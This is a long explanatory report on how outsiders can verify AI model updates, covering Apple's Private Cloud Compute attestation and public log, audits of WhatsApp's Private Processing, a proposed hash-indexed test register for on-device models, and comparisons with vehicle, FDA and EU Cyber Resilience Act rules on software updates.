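Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is the server system that Apple devices use for AI requests too demanding for their on-device models. For example, a Mac running macOS 15.4 could rewrite an email in a friendlier tone by itself but used PCC to summarise it. Users never install PCC, but this report covers it because Apple lets outsiders inspect each release of its software. A user's device will not send data to a server whose software is not in a public log, whereas Google leaves volunteers to check its app logs.

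Outside inspection works better for the server software than for the model. Outsiders can download and run the software, but not the weights used to answer users' requests. On phones and PCs, outsiders can often obtain the weights but usually have no official hash to compare them with.

### From the public log to the user's request

A server has to read a request to answer it, so encryption alone cannot hide the text from the company running the server. Apple promises that Private Cloud Compute (PCC) deletes each request after answering it and that Apple staff cannot read it. Apple's June 2024 design post, *Private Cloud Compute*, describes how outsiders can check these promises.

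Apple records the hashes of a release's code in an append-only log, then publishes the software so that researchers can inspect it and compare its hashes with the log. Each server produces an attestation listing the hashes of the software it is running. The user's device compares these hashes with the log and encrypts the request so that only servers running a logged release can read it.

If an employee added code that secretly saved requests, the altered software would have a different hash, and devices would not send it anything unless Apple logged it. If Apple did log it, nobody could remove the entry without detection, and researchers could examine the software once Apple published it.

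Apple allows itself up to 90 days after the log entry to publish the software, so a release may handle requests for weeks before anyone outside Apple has seen it. The log still preserves evidence and should deter Apple from releasing harmful software.

PCC also makes it hard to target one person. A relay run by another company hides the user's IP address, and Apple's system picks candidate servers without information that identifies the user. So an attacker who took over one server would receive a small share of all requests but could not steer a particular journalist's requests to it.

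### What Apple discloses about the weights

Apple protects models on its servers with the same kind of hash tree that seals an iPhone's system volume, so altered weights should fail a check when the server reads them. Apple states that the attestation includes all code on the server, but it is unclear from the design post whether it also identifies the model, so a user's device may not be able to tell if Apple has replaced one model with another.

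Outside researchers cannot inspect the model weights. Apple promises to publish the operating system, applications and other executables. Researchers who run this software get demonstration models instead of the real ones. They can investigate whether a server keeps or leaks requests, but they have to test the live service to find out whether a new model summarises emails less accurately than the old one.

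### What researchers can test and what they have found

Attestation identifies the software on a server but does not show that it is free of flaws or backdoors, as *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) explains, so someone still has to examine it. In October 2024, Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* introduced a research environment that runs the server software on a Mac with at least 16 GB of memory. Researchers can check the log's consistency, start any published release and modify it to see how it behaves. Apple also published the source code of some security components and offered up to $100,000 for a way to run code that the attestation does not cover. It had given outside auditors early access, but the announcement does not name them or report their findings.

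The most detailed independent results come from *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers examined how PCC checks that a request comes from a genuine Apple device. Each device holds a long-lived token, which it uses to obtain one-time tokens for individual requests. The researchers altered and swapped these tokens to see what the servers would accept.

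Some of the documented checks did not work. A one-time token worked between two and five times, and the servers accepted a one-time token from one Mac alongside a long-lived token from another. They also accepted a long-lived token with a blanked-out signature, although Apple's published source code contains a check for this. None of these faults exposed another user's requests, and the researchers still needed a valid one-time token. Apple clarified its documentation in response but left the checks unchanged.

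The unused signature check shows why reading the source code is not enough. Apple publishes only part of the code, and outsiders cannot rebuild the released programs from it. Settings may also change how a program behaves. The contents page of Apple's security guide, as recorded by ConductAtlas, lists properties that Apple can configure while a server is running. Such a setting could explain why the check was unused, but Dittmar and colleagues did not establish the cause.

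The researchers also tested the model itself. PCC had no interface for outside developers, so they turned off two security protections on a research Mac and sent the model questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that Apple also uses. With five worked examples before each question, the method Apple used in 2024, the model scored noticeably below Apple's published result. When the researchers asked it to reason step by step, its score was between Apple's 2024 and 2025 figures. Because the score depends on how the questions are asked, the lower result is only weak evidence that Apple's servers run a different model from the one it reported on.

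The tests ran from December 2025 to early March 2026. The researchers repeated selected questions, got the same results and concluded that the model had not changed. This is a useful way to monitor a model whose weights are secret, but a short list of questions can miss small changes.

Apple's usage limits make larger tests difficult. One long-lived token allowed about 1,000 requests a day, but sending as few as 400 in a row could trigger a block lasting one to two months. The 300 questions needed to catch a 1% failure rate would fit narrowly within these limits. Dittmar and colleagues asked thousands of questions by collecting tokens from several devices in their laboratory, which an official assessor shouldn't have to do.

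### The move into Google's data centres

In June 2026 Apple announced that PCC would also run on NVIDIA GPUs in Google Cloud, for tasks such as complex reasoning and using other software tools. PCC had previously run only on Apple's own chips. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the new servers also use Intel processors and a Google security chip. Apple still approves all the software, and its devices trust only software that Apple has approved.

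The hardware now comes from several companies. For any component that could leak user data, the attestation depends on at least two independent vendors, so a key stolen from one of them should not be enough to forge it. Apple also keeps an append-only record of every Google machine in the system, which makes it harder to add a tampered server unnoticed.

Outsiders have more to inspect as a result. Apple treats everything from the firmware to the applications as software it must open to inspection. It has promised to publish all of it and to give researchers access to live servers in a special research mode, which would go beyond running a copy on a Mac.

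Apple phased in the protections during a summer preview, and its announcement does not list which ones were missing at the start. InfoQ (2026) reported that Apple was still using its own servers alongside Google's and had not disclosed which Google Cloud regions were involved. The tests by Dittmar and colleagues ended before the expansion, so they provide no evidence about the new servers.

### WhatsApp's Private Processing

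Meta has built a similar system, Private Processing, for WhatsApp features such as summarising unread messages. It runs in trusted execution environments (TEEs), protected areas of a server that the operator's other software cannot read or change. As with PCC, the user's phone checks the server's attestation before sending any messages.

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, operates the log. A phone accepts a server only if Cloudflare has signed the hashes of its software, so Meta cannot use unlogged software without Cloudflare's help. But Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) describes the log as a simple list, not a hash tree. Outsiders therefore lack the compact proofs that would show whether Cloudflare had removed an entry, and must trust Cloudflare more.

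Meta is clearer than Apple about the model. It logs a hash of the weights and of the system prompts (the standing instructions given to the model), and the server verifies both before loading them. An outsider should be able to see from the log that Meta has replaced the model, but can't find out what changed because the files themselves are private. Meta gives its software only to researchers it considers eligible, whereas anyone can download Apple's.

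The log entries expire, which limits rollback attacks. Meta releases new base system images every week. Each image remains valid for weeks, and each model for months. Meta also publishes a signed list of withdrawn files every three hours, and each list expires after a day.

### What the two WhatsApp audits found

Meta commissioned two security firms to examine the system before launch. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) reports NCC Group's review, which took 115 person-days and produced 21 findings. Meta fixed 16 and accepted the risk of four, and the remaining one was not yet fixed. Trail of Bits spent 12 weeks on its review and found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. Meta fully resolved 16, partly addressed four and left eight minor ones open.

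The table shows four of the faults. Trail of Bits reported the first three in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), and NCC Group reported the last.

| Fault | What an attacker could have done | Meta's fix |
|---|---|---|
| The server loaded some settings after the hashing step | Run malicious code on a server that still passed attestation | Strict checks on those settings |
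| Attestations did not include a random number from the phone | Use one stolen attestation to run a fake server indefinitely | A fresh attestation for each connection |
| The phone trusted the firmware's own report of its version | Pass off old, vulnerable firmware as current | Reading the version from a certificate signed by AMD, the processor's maker |
| The phone did not check the age of a logged image | Keep using an old image with known flaws | Expiry dates |

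These faults were in the checks, so a phone would have accepted a compromised server as genuine. Trail of Bits notes that Meta would have found many of them by testing how the system reacts to faulty or malicious components. Dittmar and colleagues tested Apple's servers this way by giving them altered tokens.

The firms appear to have judged the same weakness differently. NCC Group listed the missing age check among its three most notable findings, while Trail of Bits classed the lack of expiry dates as informational. Counting findings by severity is therefore a poor way to compare audits.

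Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) also lists a low-severity fault that could make the check on private model files fail without warning. It notes that the servers stored models as pickle files, which can run code when loaded. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) describes how the firm had earlier used this format to replace a model's weights during loading. Meta says its private files contain no code, but outsiders cannot confirm this without seeing the files. A format that stores only numbers would make the claim easier to believe.

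Trail of Bits also reported, as a high-severity finding, that outsiders could not rebuild the server images from source code. In its 2026 post, the firm described full reproducibility as still a challenge. NCC Group likewise concluded that users must trust Meta not to hide malicious behaviour in closed-source software, and not to collude with Cloudflare or Fastly, which runs the relay that hides users' addresses.

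### A test record for each on-device model

An outside assessor could apply the same idea to the models on phones and PCs. The supplier would send the assessor each new model before release. The assessor would calculate the model's hash, test it on a fixed set of questions and publish the results under that hash. An entry might show that the Qualcomm build of version 7 answered 271 of 300 questions correctly and got six wrong that version 6 had answered correctly. A developer investigating a complaint could then look up the user's model and check for known weaknesses.

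The assessor would also sign the hash, and the supplier could use The Update Framework's rules for multiple signatures to require this signature before release.

If the questions are public, the supplier could train the model to answer them. The assessor could keep half of them secret and publish a hash of the secret half in advance. When the assessor later retires and publishes those questions, anyone can confirm that they haven't changed.

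This would fill the main gap in PCC and Private Processing, where outsiders can study the software in detail but know little about each model's answers.

### Secret weights and multiple builds

Suppliers may refuse to give an assessor their weights. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, lists the fear of leaking weights among the main obstacles to trust between model owners and the companies that run their models. This objection is weaker for on-device models. The supplier has already sent the file to millions of users, and researchers have extracted many such models, so sharing it with an assessor under contract adds little risk.

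If a supplier still objects, the assessor could test the model inside a TEE. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* describes keeping the weights encrypted and releasing the key only to a machine running approved software. The assessor would send questions to that machine and receive the answers with an attestation of the model's hash, but would never see the weights. Without the attestation, the supplier could run a better model for the test than the one it ships.

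A model tested on a server may behave differently on a phone's NPU, so the assessor would still need some real devices. For Phi Silica's six builds, running all 300 questions on one build and 50 on each of the other five would take 550 answers instead of 1,800. The shorter test could miss a fault limited to one chip, but it would catch a build that produced obvious nonsense.

### Audit time and release frequency

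A full security audit takes far too long to repeat for every release. If NCC Group repeated its 115-day review for each of Meta's weekly system images, the work would occupy 23 people full time:

115 person-days ÷ 5 working days = 23 people

NCC Group (2025) spent at least 85 person-days auditing Google's similar Private AI Compute system. Reviewing only each week's changes would take much less time, but a small change can affect code that the auditor examined months earlier. NCC Group warns that the Meta code it reviewed may differ from the version Meta launched.

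Testing a model's answers is much cheaper. At Phi Silica's rate of about four packages a month, with 300 questions each and one minute to mark each answer, a person would need 20 hours a month:

4 packages × 300 answers × 1 minute = 20 hours

A sensible approach would be to test every model automatically and fully audit the update and checking software once a year, or sooner after a major redesign.

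### Payment and independence

Meta commissioned both WhatsApp audits and wrote the seven security and privacy assurances that NCC Group assessed. An auditor that depends on a supplier for future work has a reason to avoid upsetting it, and the supplier can decide what the audit covers. The reports are still useful because they disclose serious faults and list the ones Meta chose not to fix.

Dittmar and colleagues had German public funding, so Apple did not choose their questions. But they also lacked Apple's cooperation, and an academic paper every year or two cannot keep up with regular releases. Several suppliers could instead pay into a shared fund that appoints assessors for fixed terms of perhaps three years. Each assessor's contract should guarantee the right to publish results without the supplier's approval. The fund's board would need members from outside the industry so that suppliers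 do not choose their own assessors.

### Proving that a phone runs the tested model

With PCC, the user's phone checks a separate machine and can refuse to send it data. An on-device model runs on the phone itself, so another machine, such as the assessor's server, would have to check an attestation from the phone.

Attestations from Meta's servers already cover the model as well as the operating system. The processor first hashes the basic system. A program within that system then checks each model against its log entry and adds the result to the attestation. On an Android phone, AICore could do this second step. The phone's security chip would sign the hash of the operating system together with the root hash of Gemini Nano, and the assessor could compare the model's root hash with its published results.

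The WhatsApp audits suggest that a phone could pass the check and still behave differently from the tested version if it loaded settings or an adapter afterward. They also suggest that an old attestation could hide a later change, so the assessor would have to send a new random number each time. Even a correct attestation would show only which model the phone had loaded, and an attacker might still alter the copy in memory.

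Users' privacy would need protection too, because regular reports from a phone could reveal when and how its owner uses it. For most purposes, attestations from a few thousand volunteers would be enough to show whether the tested model is the one people receive.

### Services that already do part of this

Tinfoil (2025) says its server-based AI services combine public code, automated builds, a public log and attestation that the user's software checks. According to IOActive's *Microsoft Signing Transparency Service Security Assessment* (2025), Microsoft designed its Signing Transparency service to let outsiders confirm where deployed software came from, and hired IOActive, a security firm, to assess it. Neither description includes testing each new model's answers.

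As of November 2026, no public service appears to test every release of a major on-device model and publish the results by hash. Someone could start a small one without the suppliers' help. Dittmar and colleagues have published the software they used to test PCC, and Apple's on-device model would be easier to query because any developer's app can use it. An assessor could run the same 300 questions on a few iPhones before and after each system update. But to publish the results by hash, the assessor would have to extract the model file or persuade Apple to disclose its hash.

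## Vehicles and medical devices: approval of changes before they are made

Apple and Meta voluntarily opened their AI servers to outside inspection, but carmakers and makers of medical devices must get regulators' approval for some changes before customers receive them. Under UN rules, regulators certify a carmaker's process for making updates, and China requires carmakers to file details of their updates with the government. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a range of future changes to a medical device.

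The FDA's method is probably the best fit for AI models. A manufacturer can retrain its model without seeking new approval, as long as each version stays within an agreed plan and passes the plan's tests. This could also work for an on-device model with a narrow task, such as detecting scams. It is much harder to apply to a writing assistant, because nobody can list in advance everything people will ask it to write.

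### The UN rules: certifying the carmaker's process

In many countries a carmaker must get type approval, an official decision that a vehicle design meets the rules, before selling cars of that design. Software updates complicate this because they change cars whose design an authority has already approved. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 156*, in force since January 2021, addresses this for vehicles that can receive updates, including cars, lorries, trailers and tractors.

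The regulation defines software as digital data as well as instructions, and it counts a change of settings as an update. New weights for a model that recognises pedestrians would therefore fall under the same rules as new program code. CrowdStrike, by contrast, applied weaker controls to its detection rules than to its code.

A carmaker first needs a certificate for its software update management system, meaning its procedures for preparing, testing and delivering updates. Each country appoints an authority to assess carmakers and issue the certificates. In the Netherlands, the vehicle authority RDW or a technical service it designates audits the system, and RDW then issues the certificate, according to RDW's *Software updates*.

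A certificate lasts for up to three years. The authority can check the carmaker at any time and withdraw the certificate if the carmaker no longer meets the requirements. Existing type approvals stay valid after a certificate expires, which protects owners but means that expiry mainly affects the carmaker's future models.

The audit covers several problems that also arise on phones and PCs. The carmaker must be able to identify every software version and its hash, find out which other systems depend on the updated one, and confirm that the update is compatible with the last known configuration of each target vehicle. For every update, the carmaker must record the purpose, the systems affected, whether it sought approval, and confirmation that the update passed its tests. Microsoft's notes for Phi Silica contain much less, but they are public, whereas a carmaker has to show its records only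 to the authorities.

The authority or its technical service must also test a vehicle of the type to confirm that the carmaker does what its documents describe. But the tests use samples, and the regulation does not require anyone outside the company to test each later update.

### The software identification number

Inspectors can tell which approved software a car contains from its RX Software Identification Number (RXSWIN), which the regulation uses to link the software to a particular type approval. UL Solutions' *Software Update Management Systems According to UNECE R156* gives the example of steering, which UN Regulation No. 79 covers. The number would start with "RX79", followed by an identifier for the steering software's version.

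The inspector can read the number through the car's standard diagnostic port. The carmaker keeps a register of the software versions and hashes that each number covers, before and after every update. The register resembles the public record proposed earlier for Chrome's models, but it is for authorities.

A carmaker has to change the number only when an update leads to a new or extended type approval, so two cars with the same number may have different software. UL Solutions recommends a unique number for each software version, which the regulation does not require. The car reports its own number, so an altered car could report a false one, just as a compromised phone could report false hashes. The regulation requires carmakers to protect against this, but they explain their methods to the authority in confidence.

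Under the 2021 text, the number is optional. A carmaker that doesn't store it on the vehicle must instead declare the software versions to the authority and make them readable through the diagnostic port. An April 2024 proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2024), would make the number compulsory and let countries phase out new registrations of vehicles without it by 2028. In November 2025 the UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted amendments to the provisions on the number. By September 2026 a UN working party was considering similar provisions for other vehicle regulations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposed changes to GRVA/2026/27*.

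### Authenticity and recovery

The regulation requires carmakers to protect the authenticity and integrity of updates so as to "reasonably prevent" tampering and invalid updates. It does not prescribe digital signatures or any other method, so carmakers can adopt better methods without waiting for a new regulation, but the strength of the protection depends heavily on the auditor. The regulation also doesn't mention rollback attacks or require a load-time check on a model already in the car.

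After a failed or interrupted over-the-air update, the car must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. It may start an update only if it has enough power to finish it and, if necessary, undo it. If installing an update while driving could be unsafe, the carmaker must ensure that nobody can drive the car until the update is finished.

These rules suit an update that stops halfway. The regulation does not define a failed update, so a new model that installs correctly but makes the car brake for shadows might well count as a success, as CrowdStrike's faulty file would have. To cover such faults, a carmaker would have to keep the previous model after installation and decide which behaviour should trigger switching back to it.

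Before an update runs, the carmaker must be able to tell the user what it is for and how it will change the vehicle's functions. One notice can cover a group of similar updates, but a driver should still learn more from it than a PC owner learns from the phrase "includes improvements".

### When a vehicle update needs new approval

The carmaker is the first to judge whether an update needs approval. It must assess whether the update affects an approved system, adds or enables functions that were absent when the authority approved the vehicle, or makes earlier test results out of date. If a change affects the vehicle's technical performance or the documents behind its approval, the carmaker must notify the authority. The authority can then accept the change under the existing approval or require a new test report.

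An update that changes the colours of the navigation map probably needs no approval. But retraining the model that recognises pedestrians for emergency braking could change the results of the braking tests the authority relied on, so the carmaker should notify the authority before releasing that update.

A carmaker could get this wrong without intending to deceive anyone. The retrained model might pass the original braking tests and still have negative flips, such as missing pedestrians in dark coats whom the old version detected. If the carmaker concluded from the tests that nothing relevant had changed, the authority might never see the update. The certificate is supposed to make such mistakes less likely, but it is based on a check of the carmaker's procedure for making these decisions, not of each decision.

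### China's rules on vehicle updates

China asks for more information about individual updates. Its industry ministry and market regulator issued a joint notice on 25 February 2025, according to CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission*. The notice covers cars that have driver-assistance systems and can receive over-the-air updates. Digital Policy Alert's *China* reports that it took effect three days later and requires carmakers to test safety features and submit details of their updates.

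A carmaker that files an update tells the authority what it plans to release, while one that needs approval must also wait for permission. A filing rule can keep up with frequent updates and leaves a record for investigators, but it does not by itself prevent a bad release. APA Engineering states that critical updates in China also need approval in advance. This is a vendor's summary of the notice, so it is weak evidence of which updates need approval and which only need to be filed.

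According to the same summary, an update that fixes a defect counts as a recall, and the carmaker must stop making and selling the affected vehicles until it fixes the defect. Such a rule would prevent a company from quietly repairing a dangerous fault, but it could also tempt a company to describe a repair as an improvement, because admitting a defect would be expensive.

Driver assistance accounted for 2.56 million recalled vehicles in 2024, or 23% of the year's total, according to China Daily's *China stepping up strategic push into smart mobility*. The figure does not show how many of the faults came from updates. It also includes faults that were fixed by an update, if such repairs count as recalls.

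In August 2025 China's market regulator proposed stricter rules for electric and other new-energy vehicles. The draft required carmakers to file over-the-air updates before releasing them (Ge, 2025, *China Solicits Feedback on Draft Rules for Intelligent Connected Vehicle Control*). It also banned untested updates and updates that hide a vehicle's faults, according to Telematics Wire's *China proposes new safety rules for smart EVs* (2025). The consultation closed in September. In October China Daily reported that the regulator planned a reporting system for over-the-air updates, which suggests that it was not yet collecting complete information about them.

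### How a predetermined change control plan works

A manufacturer that changes the AI model in an FDA-authorised medical device normally needs to make a new submission to FDA if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress created an exception. The manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its original submission, and if FDA authorises the plan, changes consistent with it need no further submission.

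FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends a three-part plan, as did the version it replaced. The right-hand column of the table applies the three parts to an invented example, a model that checks adult chest X-rays for collapsed lungs.

| Part of the plan | What it should cover | X-ray example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The planned changes | Retrain the model on images from more makes of X-ray machine |
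| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will make, test and release each change | Test each version on 1,000 X-rays from other hospitals and release it only if it meets fixed limits |
| Impact assessment | Benefits, risks and ways to reduce the risks | More hospitals can use the model, but it may start to miss cases it used to find, so the protocol limits such misses |

The description has to be narrow. In a related draft for medical devices generally, FDA asked for "only a few, specific modifications" that the manufacturer can test, as quoted in King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices*. A plan to improve the model with new data would be too vague. FDA also asked manufacturers to give a reason for each change and recommended a table showing which parts of the protocol apply to it, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Predetermined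 Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024).

The protocol matters most because it sets the pass marks before the manufacturer sees any results. In its December 2024 guidance, FDA says test data should be independent of the data used to build the model and should generally come from different sites. Otherwise a model could score well by recognising the quirks of one hospital's machines. The guidance covers both retraining by staff and automatic retraining by software. The FDA Group's summary of the draft guidance for devices in general also lists plans for informing and training users, and for monitoring the device after release.

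An authorised plan becomes part of the device's authorisation. The law also lets FDA require notification if the device does not work as intended under the plan. The guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer can propose another way of meeting the law.

### Retraining an X-ray model within its plan

Suppose the 1,000 test X-rays include 500 with a collapsed lung and 500 without. The plan sets four limits for each new version:

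- It must find at least 450 of the 500 collapsed lungs.
- It must raise no more than 50 false alarms.
- It must miss no more than 10 of the cases that the old version found.
- It must find at least 85% of the cases from each make of X-ray machine.

The old version found 455 cases. The retrained version finds 465, raises 40 false alarms and misses 8 of the cases that the old version found, so it meets the first three limits. However, 50 of the collapsed lungs are in images from one newly added make of machine, and the model finds only 41 of them:

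41 ÷ 50 = 82%

The manufacturer cannot release this version under the plan, even though it is better on average, but can add more images from that make and try again. If the next version meets all four limits, the manufacturer can release it without asking FDA.

Repeated attempts create a risk of passing by luck. If a model really finds only 80% of cases from the new make, it still has about a 19% chance of finding at least 43 out of 50, which is enough to pass. Over five attempts, each with a fresh set of 50 cases, the chance of at least one pass is:

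1 − 0.81⁵ ≈ 65%

A larger test solves most of this problem. With 400 cases from that make, the chance of a lucky pass falls below 1% per attempt. The plan should also limit the number of attempts, and the manufacturer should report the versions that failed.

Small losses could also accumulate if the manufacturer compares each version only with the previous one. FDA guards against a similar problem when a company seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with one already on the market. If the older device has a plan, the company must compare the new device with the version that FDA reviewed, not a version changed later under the plan. The X-ray manufacturer could likewise test every retrained version against the original.

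### A change that falls outside the plan

Suppose the manufacturer wants hospitals to use the X-ray model for children. The plan covers only adults, and the test images include no children, so meeting the four limits would show little about how well the model works for children. The FDA Group's summary of the general draft appears to class new patient populations as unsuitable for a plan, along with changes that fix safety problems or may need new clinical data. The manufacturer would need to file a new submission.

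A manufacturer can change who the device is for by rewriting its instructions, without altering the model's weights. This change needs approval, but a hash of the weights would not detect it. The hash would detect retraining, which the plan may permit even if it changes every weight.

A plan for a phone's writing assistant could likewise allow retraining but require new approval before an update lets the assistant read private email or send messages without asking the user.

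Safety fixes are often the most urgent changes. If the plan for a phone model excluded them, they would need a separate emergency route, such as the short pre-agreed test suggested earlier for urgent repairs.

### Evidence from practice

By December 2024, most of the submissions with these plans that FDA had reviewed were for devices that use machine learning. FDA's guidance shows what the agency wants, but not how well the plans prevent harmful updates. A useful measure would be the rate at which manufacturers have to withdraw or correct updates made under plans. The number of authorised plans is less informative, since a manufacturer may have a plan and never use it.

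Published plans would help hospitals if they included the pass marks and each version's results. For example, a hospital with the new make of X-ray machine would want to know about the 82% result, which it could not learn from a notice stating only that the device has a plan.

The UN system has a different weakness, which appears when one authority certifies a carmaker's update system and another approves the vehicle. Germany reported that one such case caused problems with assessment and enforcement, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and proposed that the same authority do both. The UK commented that this would have large consequences for carmakers that deal with several authorities, and that general quality-management standards impose no such rule. It suggested that, in the short term, authorities could accept each other's certificates voluntarily and exchange information.

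In September 2025, several delegations opposed automatic recognition of other countries' certificates, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*. If vehicle authorities that apply the same regulation hesitate to rely on one another's audits, a phone maker is unlikely to satisfy regulators everywhere with one outside certificate.

### Which form of approval can keep pace

A supplier that releases a model every month for three years, with six builds per release like Phi Silica, would produce:

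12 months × 3 years × 6 builds = 216 builds

The amount of outside work depends on what the authority or assessor approves.

| What the outsider approves | Closest example | Reviews in three years | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each update | UN type approval, when a change affects an approved system | Up to 216 | Faults outside the reviewer's tests |
| A range of changes | FDA's change control plans | One plan, plus any change outside it | Faults that the agreed tests do not cover |
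| The supplier's process | The UN certificate for update systems | One full audit, plus spot checks | A bad model that a sound process let through |

Requiring approval for each update gives the outside reviewer the most control, but it would be hard to sustain with monthly releases. If each review took two months, two releases would always be waiting and users would never have a model less than two months old. The reviewer would also be under pressure to approve quickly. Prior approval makes more sense for rare, large changes, such as Microsoft's move from Phi Silica to Aion Instruct.

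Certifying a supplier's process easily keeps pace with frequent releases, because the number of releases barely affects the work. It would have been useful at CrowdStrike, where an auditor could have asked why detection rules skipped the staged rollout. But a certificate shows only that the supplier has a method for testing its models, so a developer can't tell from it whether this month's model summarises emails worse than last month's.

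Approving a range of changes in advance can also keep pace with frequent updates if the supplier automates the tests. The weakness of this approach is that the supplier usually runs the tests itself. An outside assessor could help by rerunning the tests on a few randomly chosen releases, with some secret questions added. With a register of versions and hashes, like the one in the UN rules, the assessor could match each result to a released model.

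### Why a writing assistant is harder to test

The X-ray model is used to answer one question, and doctors can establish the right answer with further scans. The manufacturer also knows which patients the device is for, so it can collect test images from similar patients and estimate how often the model will be wrong in use.

A writing assistant has no comparable set of cases. People use it for apologies, job applications and summaries of medical letters, and developers build it into apps that its supplier has never seen. Because AICore keeps no record of requests, Google cannot simply draw a random sample of them. It could test the model on volunteers' prompts, but the score may not predict how the model does on other people's prompts.

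Reviewers may also disagree about whether a message sounds friendly enough, whereas an X-ray either shows a collapsed lung or doesn't. A single pass mark would also count all errors equally, even though an odd word in a birthday greeting is harmless and a missing "not" in a summary of a doctor's instructions could be dangerous.

Testing each use separately quickly becomes expensive. Take 20 tasks in 10 languages, with 300 cases for each combination:

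20 × 10 × 300 = 60,000 answers

At one minute per answer, reviewers would need 1,000 hours for each build. Another AI model could mark most of the answers, but someone would have to check its marking, especially in languages where it had less training data.

Even with the marking done, it would be hard to set the 200 pass marks, one for each combination of task and language. If an update that is just as good as the old model has a 5% chance of failing each test through bad luck, it will fail about ten on average. The supplier could lower the pass marks, but more updates with real faults would then pass. Larger tests would reduce the problem but require even more marking.

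Some on-device models, such as SafetyCore and Apple's message filters, are closer to the X-ray model because they have a limited set of answers that reviewers can mostly agree on. Scam messages change faster than lung X-rays, though, so a change control plan for such a model could require new test messages every month.

The supplier of a writing assistant could begin with tasks that have checkable answers, such as copying the right date from an email into a calendar. The plan could set firm limits for those tasks and require the supplier to publish results for the others, with no pass mark. Developers who use the assistant for anything else would still have to test it themselves after each update.

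## The EU Cyber Resilience Act: legal duties for operating-system and browser updates

The European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for nearly all hardware and software sold in the EU that connects to a device or network. It covers operating systems, browsers and apps, and the AI models inside them. Suppliers must keep their products secure for years, report attacks, and reassess a product when an update changes its purpose or adds risks they had not planned for. They usually won't need an authority's approval before releasing an update, although carmakers sometimes do.

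The Act protects users much better against tampering than against poor quality. A supplier has to protect a model's weights against alteration, but the Act usually allows it to replace them with genuine weights that produce worse summaries. Most of the duties start on 11 December 2027, while the reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026.

### What the Act requires of a model update

Annex I lists the Act's security requirements. *The CRA; Annexes I–VIII*, part of the independent guide at cyberresilienceact.eu, reproduces the text. Five of the requirements are directly relevant to model updates.

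| Duty | What it would mean for a model |
|---|---|
| Protect data, programs and settings against changes the user has not authorised, and report corruption | Detect altered weights, adapters and settings files |
| Distribute updates securely | Check that a downloaded model is the supplier's and is unaltered |
| Where applicable, install security updates automatically by default, with an easy opt-out | Repair a flawed model unless the user has turned automatic repairs off |
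| Where technically feasible, provide security updates separately from functionality updates | Ship a repair without new features or a new writing style |
| Publish information about vulnerabilities once an update fixes them | Describe the flaw that the new weights fix |

Weights may not count as software. The Act defines software as computer code, which the European Commission's draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (March 2026) describes as either machine code or source code, and weights are neither. However, the duty to prevent manipulation covers stored data as well as programs, so it should protect weights in either case. The draft also states that software downloaded separately and later can be part of a product if the product needs it for its intended functions. By the same reasoning, Gemini Nano is probably part of Chrome.

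Under the Act, each supplier chooses its protections based on its own risk assessment. The Act does not prescribe hashes, signatures or load-time checks, and Annex I does not mention rollback attacks. Apple could cite its sealed system volume as one such protection. A supplier that keeps weights in a file other programs can overwrite would find it harder to argue that a single check at download is enough.

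The opt-out covers only security updates, so a supplier could comply without letting users refuse new features. The rule on separate updates helps a little, but retraining a model often changes both its security and its quality. A supplier can ship some security fixes separately, for example as a new input filter. For other fixes, it might argue that separation isn't technically feasible because it would have to train and test the model twice. That objection is more about cost than feasibility, and the Act does not say how to treat it.

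If new weights for Phi Silica fixed a vulnerability, the duty to publish information about fixed flaws would require Microsoft's update notes to give more detail than "includes improvements". The duty would not require an explanation for an update that only changed the model's quality.

### How long a supplier must repair a model

A supplier must fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period that reflects how long people are likely to use the product. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, the default is five years, and the period can be shorter only if people will probably use the product for less time. The duty also covers components from other companies, so an app developer who builds in a public model must deal with its vulnerabilities.

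The Act lets a software supplier repair only the latest version if users can move to it free of charge and without buying new hardware. This favours forced updates over letting apps pin an old model, because the supplier has no duty to repair the old one. However, if an older phone cannot run the latest operating system, the manufacturer must keep repairing the newest version that the phone can run. The same would presumably apply if the latest model needed more memory than the phone has. If a company launched one phone a year, each limited to its own model version, and supported each phone for five years, it would have to repair five models at once.

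Each security update must also remain available for at least ten years after its release. This could help an assessor who wants to rerun an old model, but only if the supplier released that model as a security update.

### Who assesses operating systems and browsers

Conformity assessment is how a manufacturer shows that a product meets the Act before selling it with the CE mark. Manufacturers can assess most products themselves. The Act is stricter for "important" products, which it divides into class I and class II according to risk. Operating systems and browsers are in class I.

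The manufacturer of a class I product can do its own assessment if it fully applies a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. Certain EU specifications and certification schemes can serve the same purpose. Otherwise, the manufacturer must involve a notified body, which is an independent assessment organisation.

| Product | Category | Who assesses it |
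|---|---|---|
| Operating system supplied as a product, such as Windows | Important, class I | The manufacturer if it fully applies a harmonised standard, otherwise an outside body |
| Browser, such as Chrome | Important, class I | The same as for an operating system |
| Phone with a built-in operating system | Default | The manufacturer |
| Note-taking app with its own model | Default | The manufacturer |
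| Intrusion detection system | Important, class II | An outside body |

A smartphone is in the default category because classification depends on a product's core functionality. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, containing an operating system does not make a smartphone an operating system. An outside body might therefore assess Windows but not an iPhone, even though both contain a language model that many apps share.

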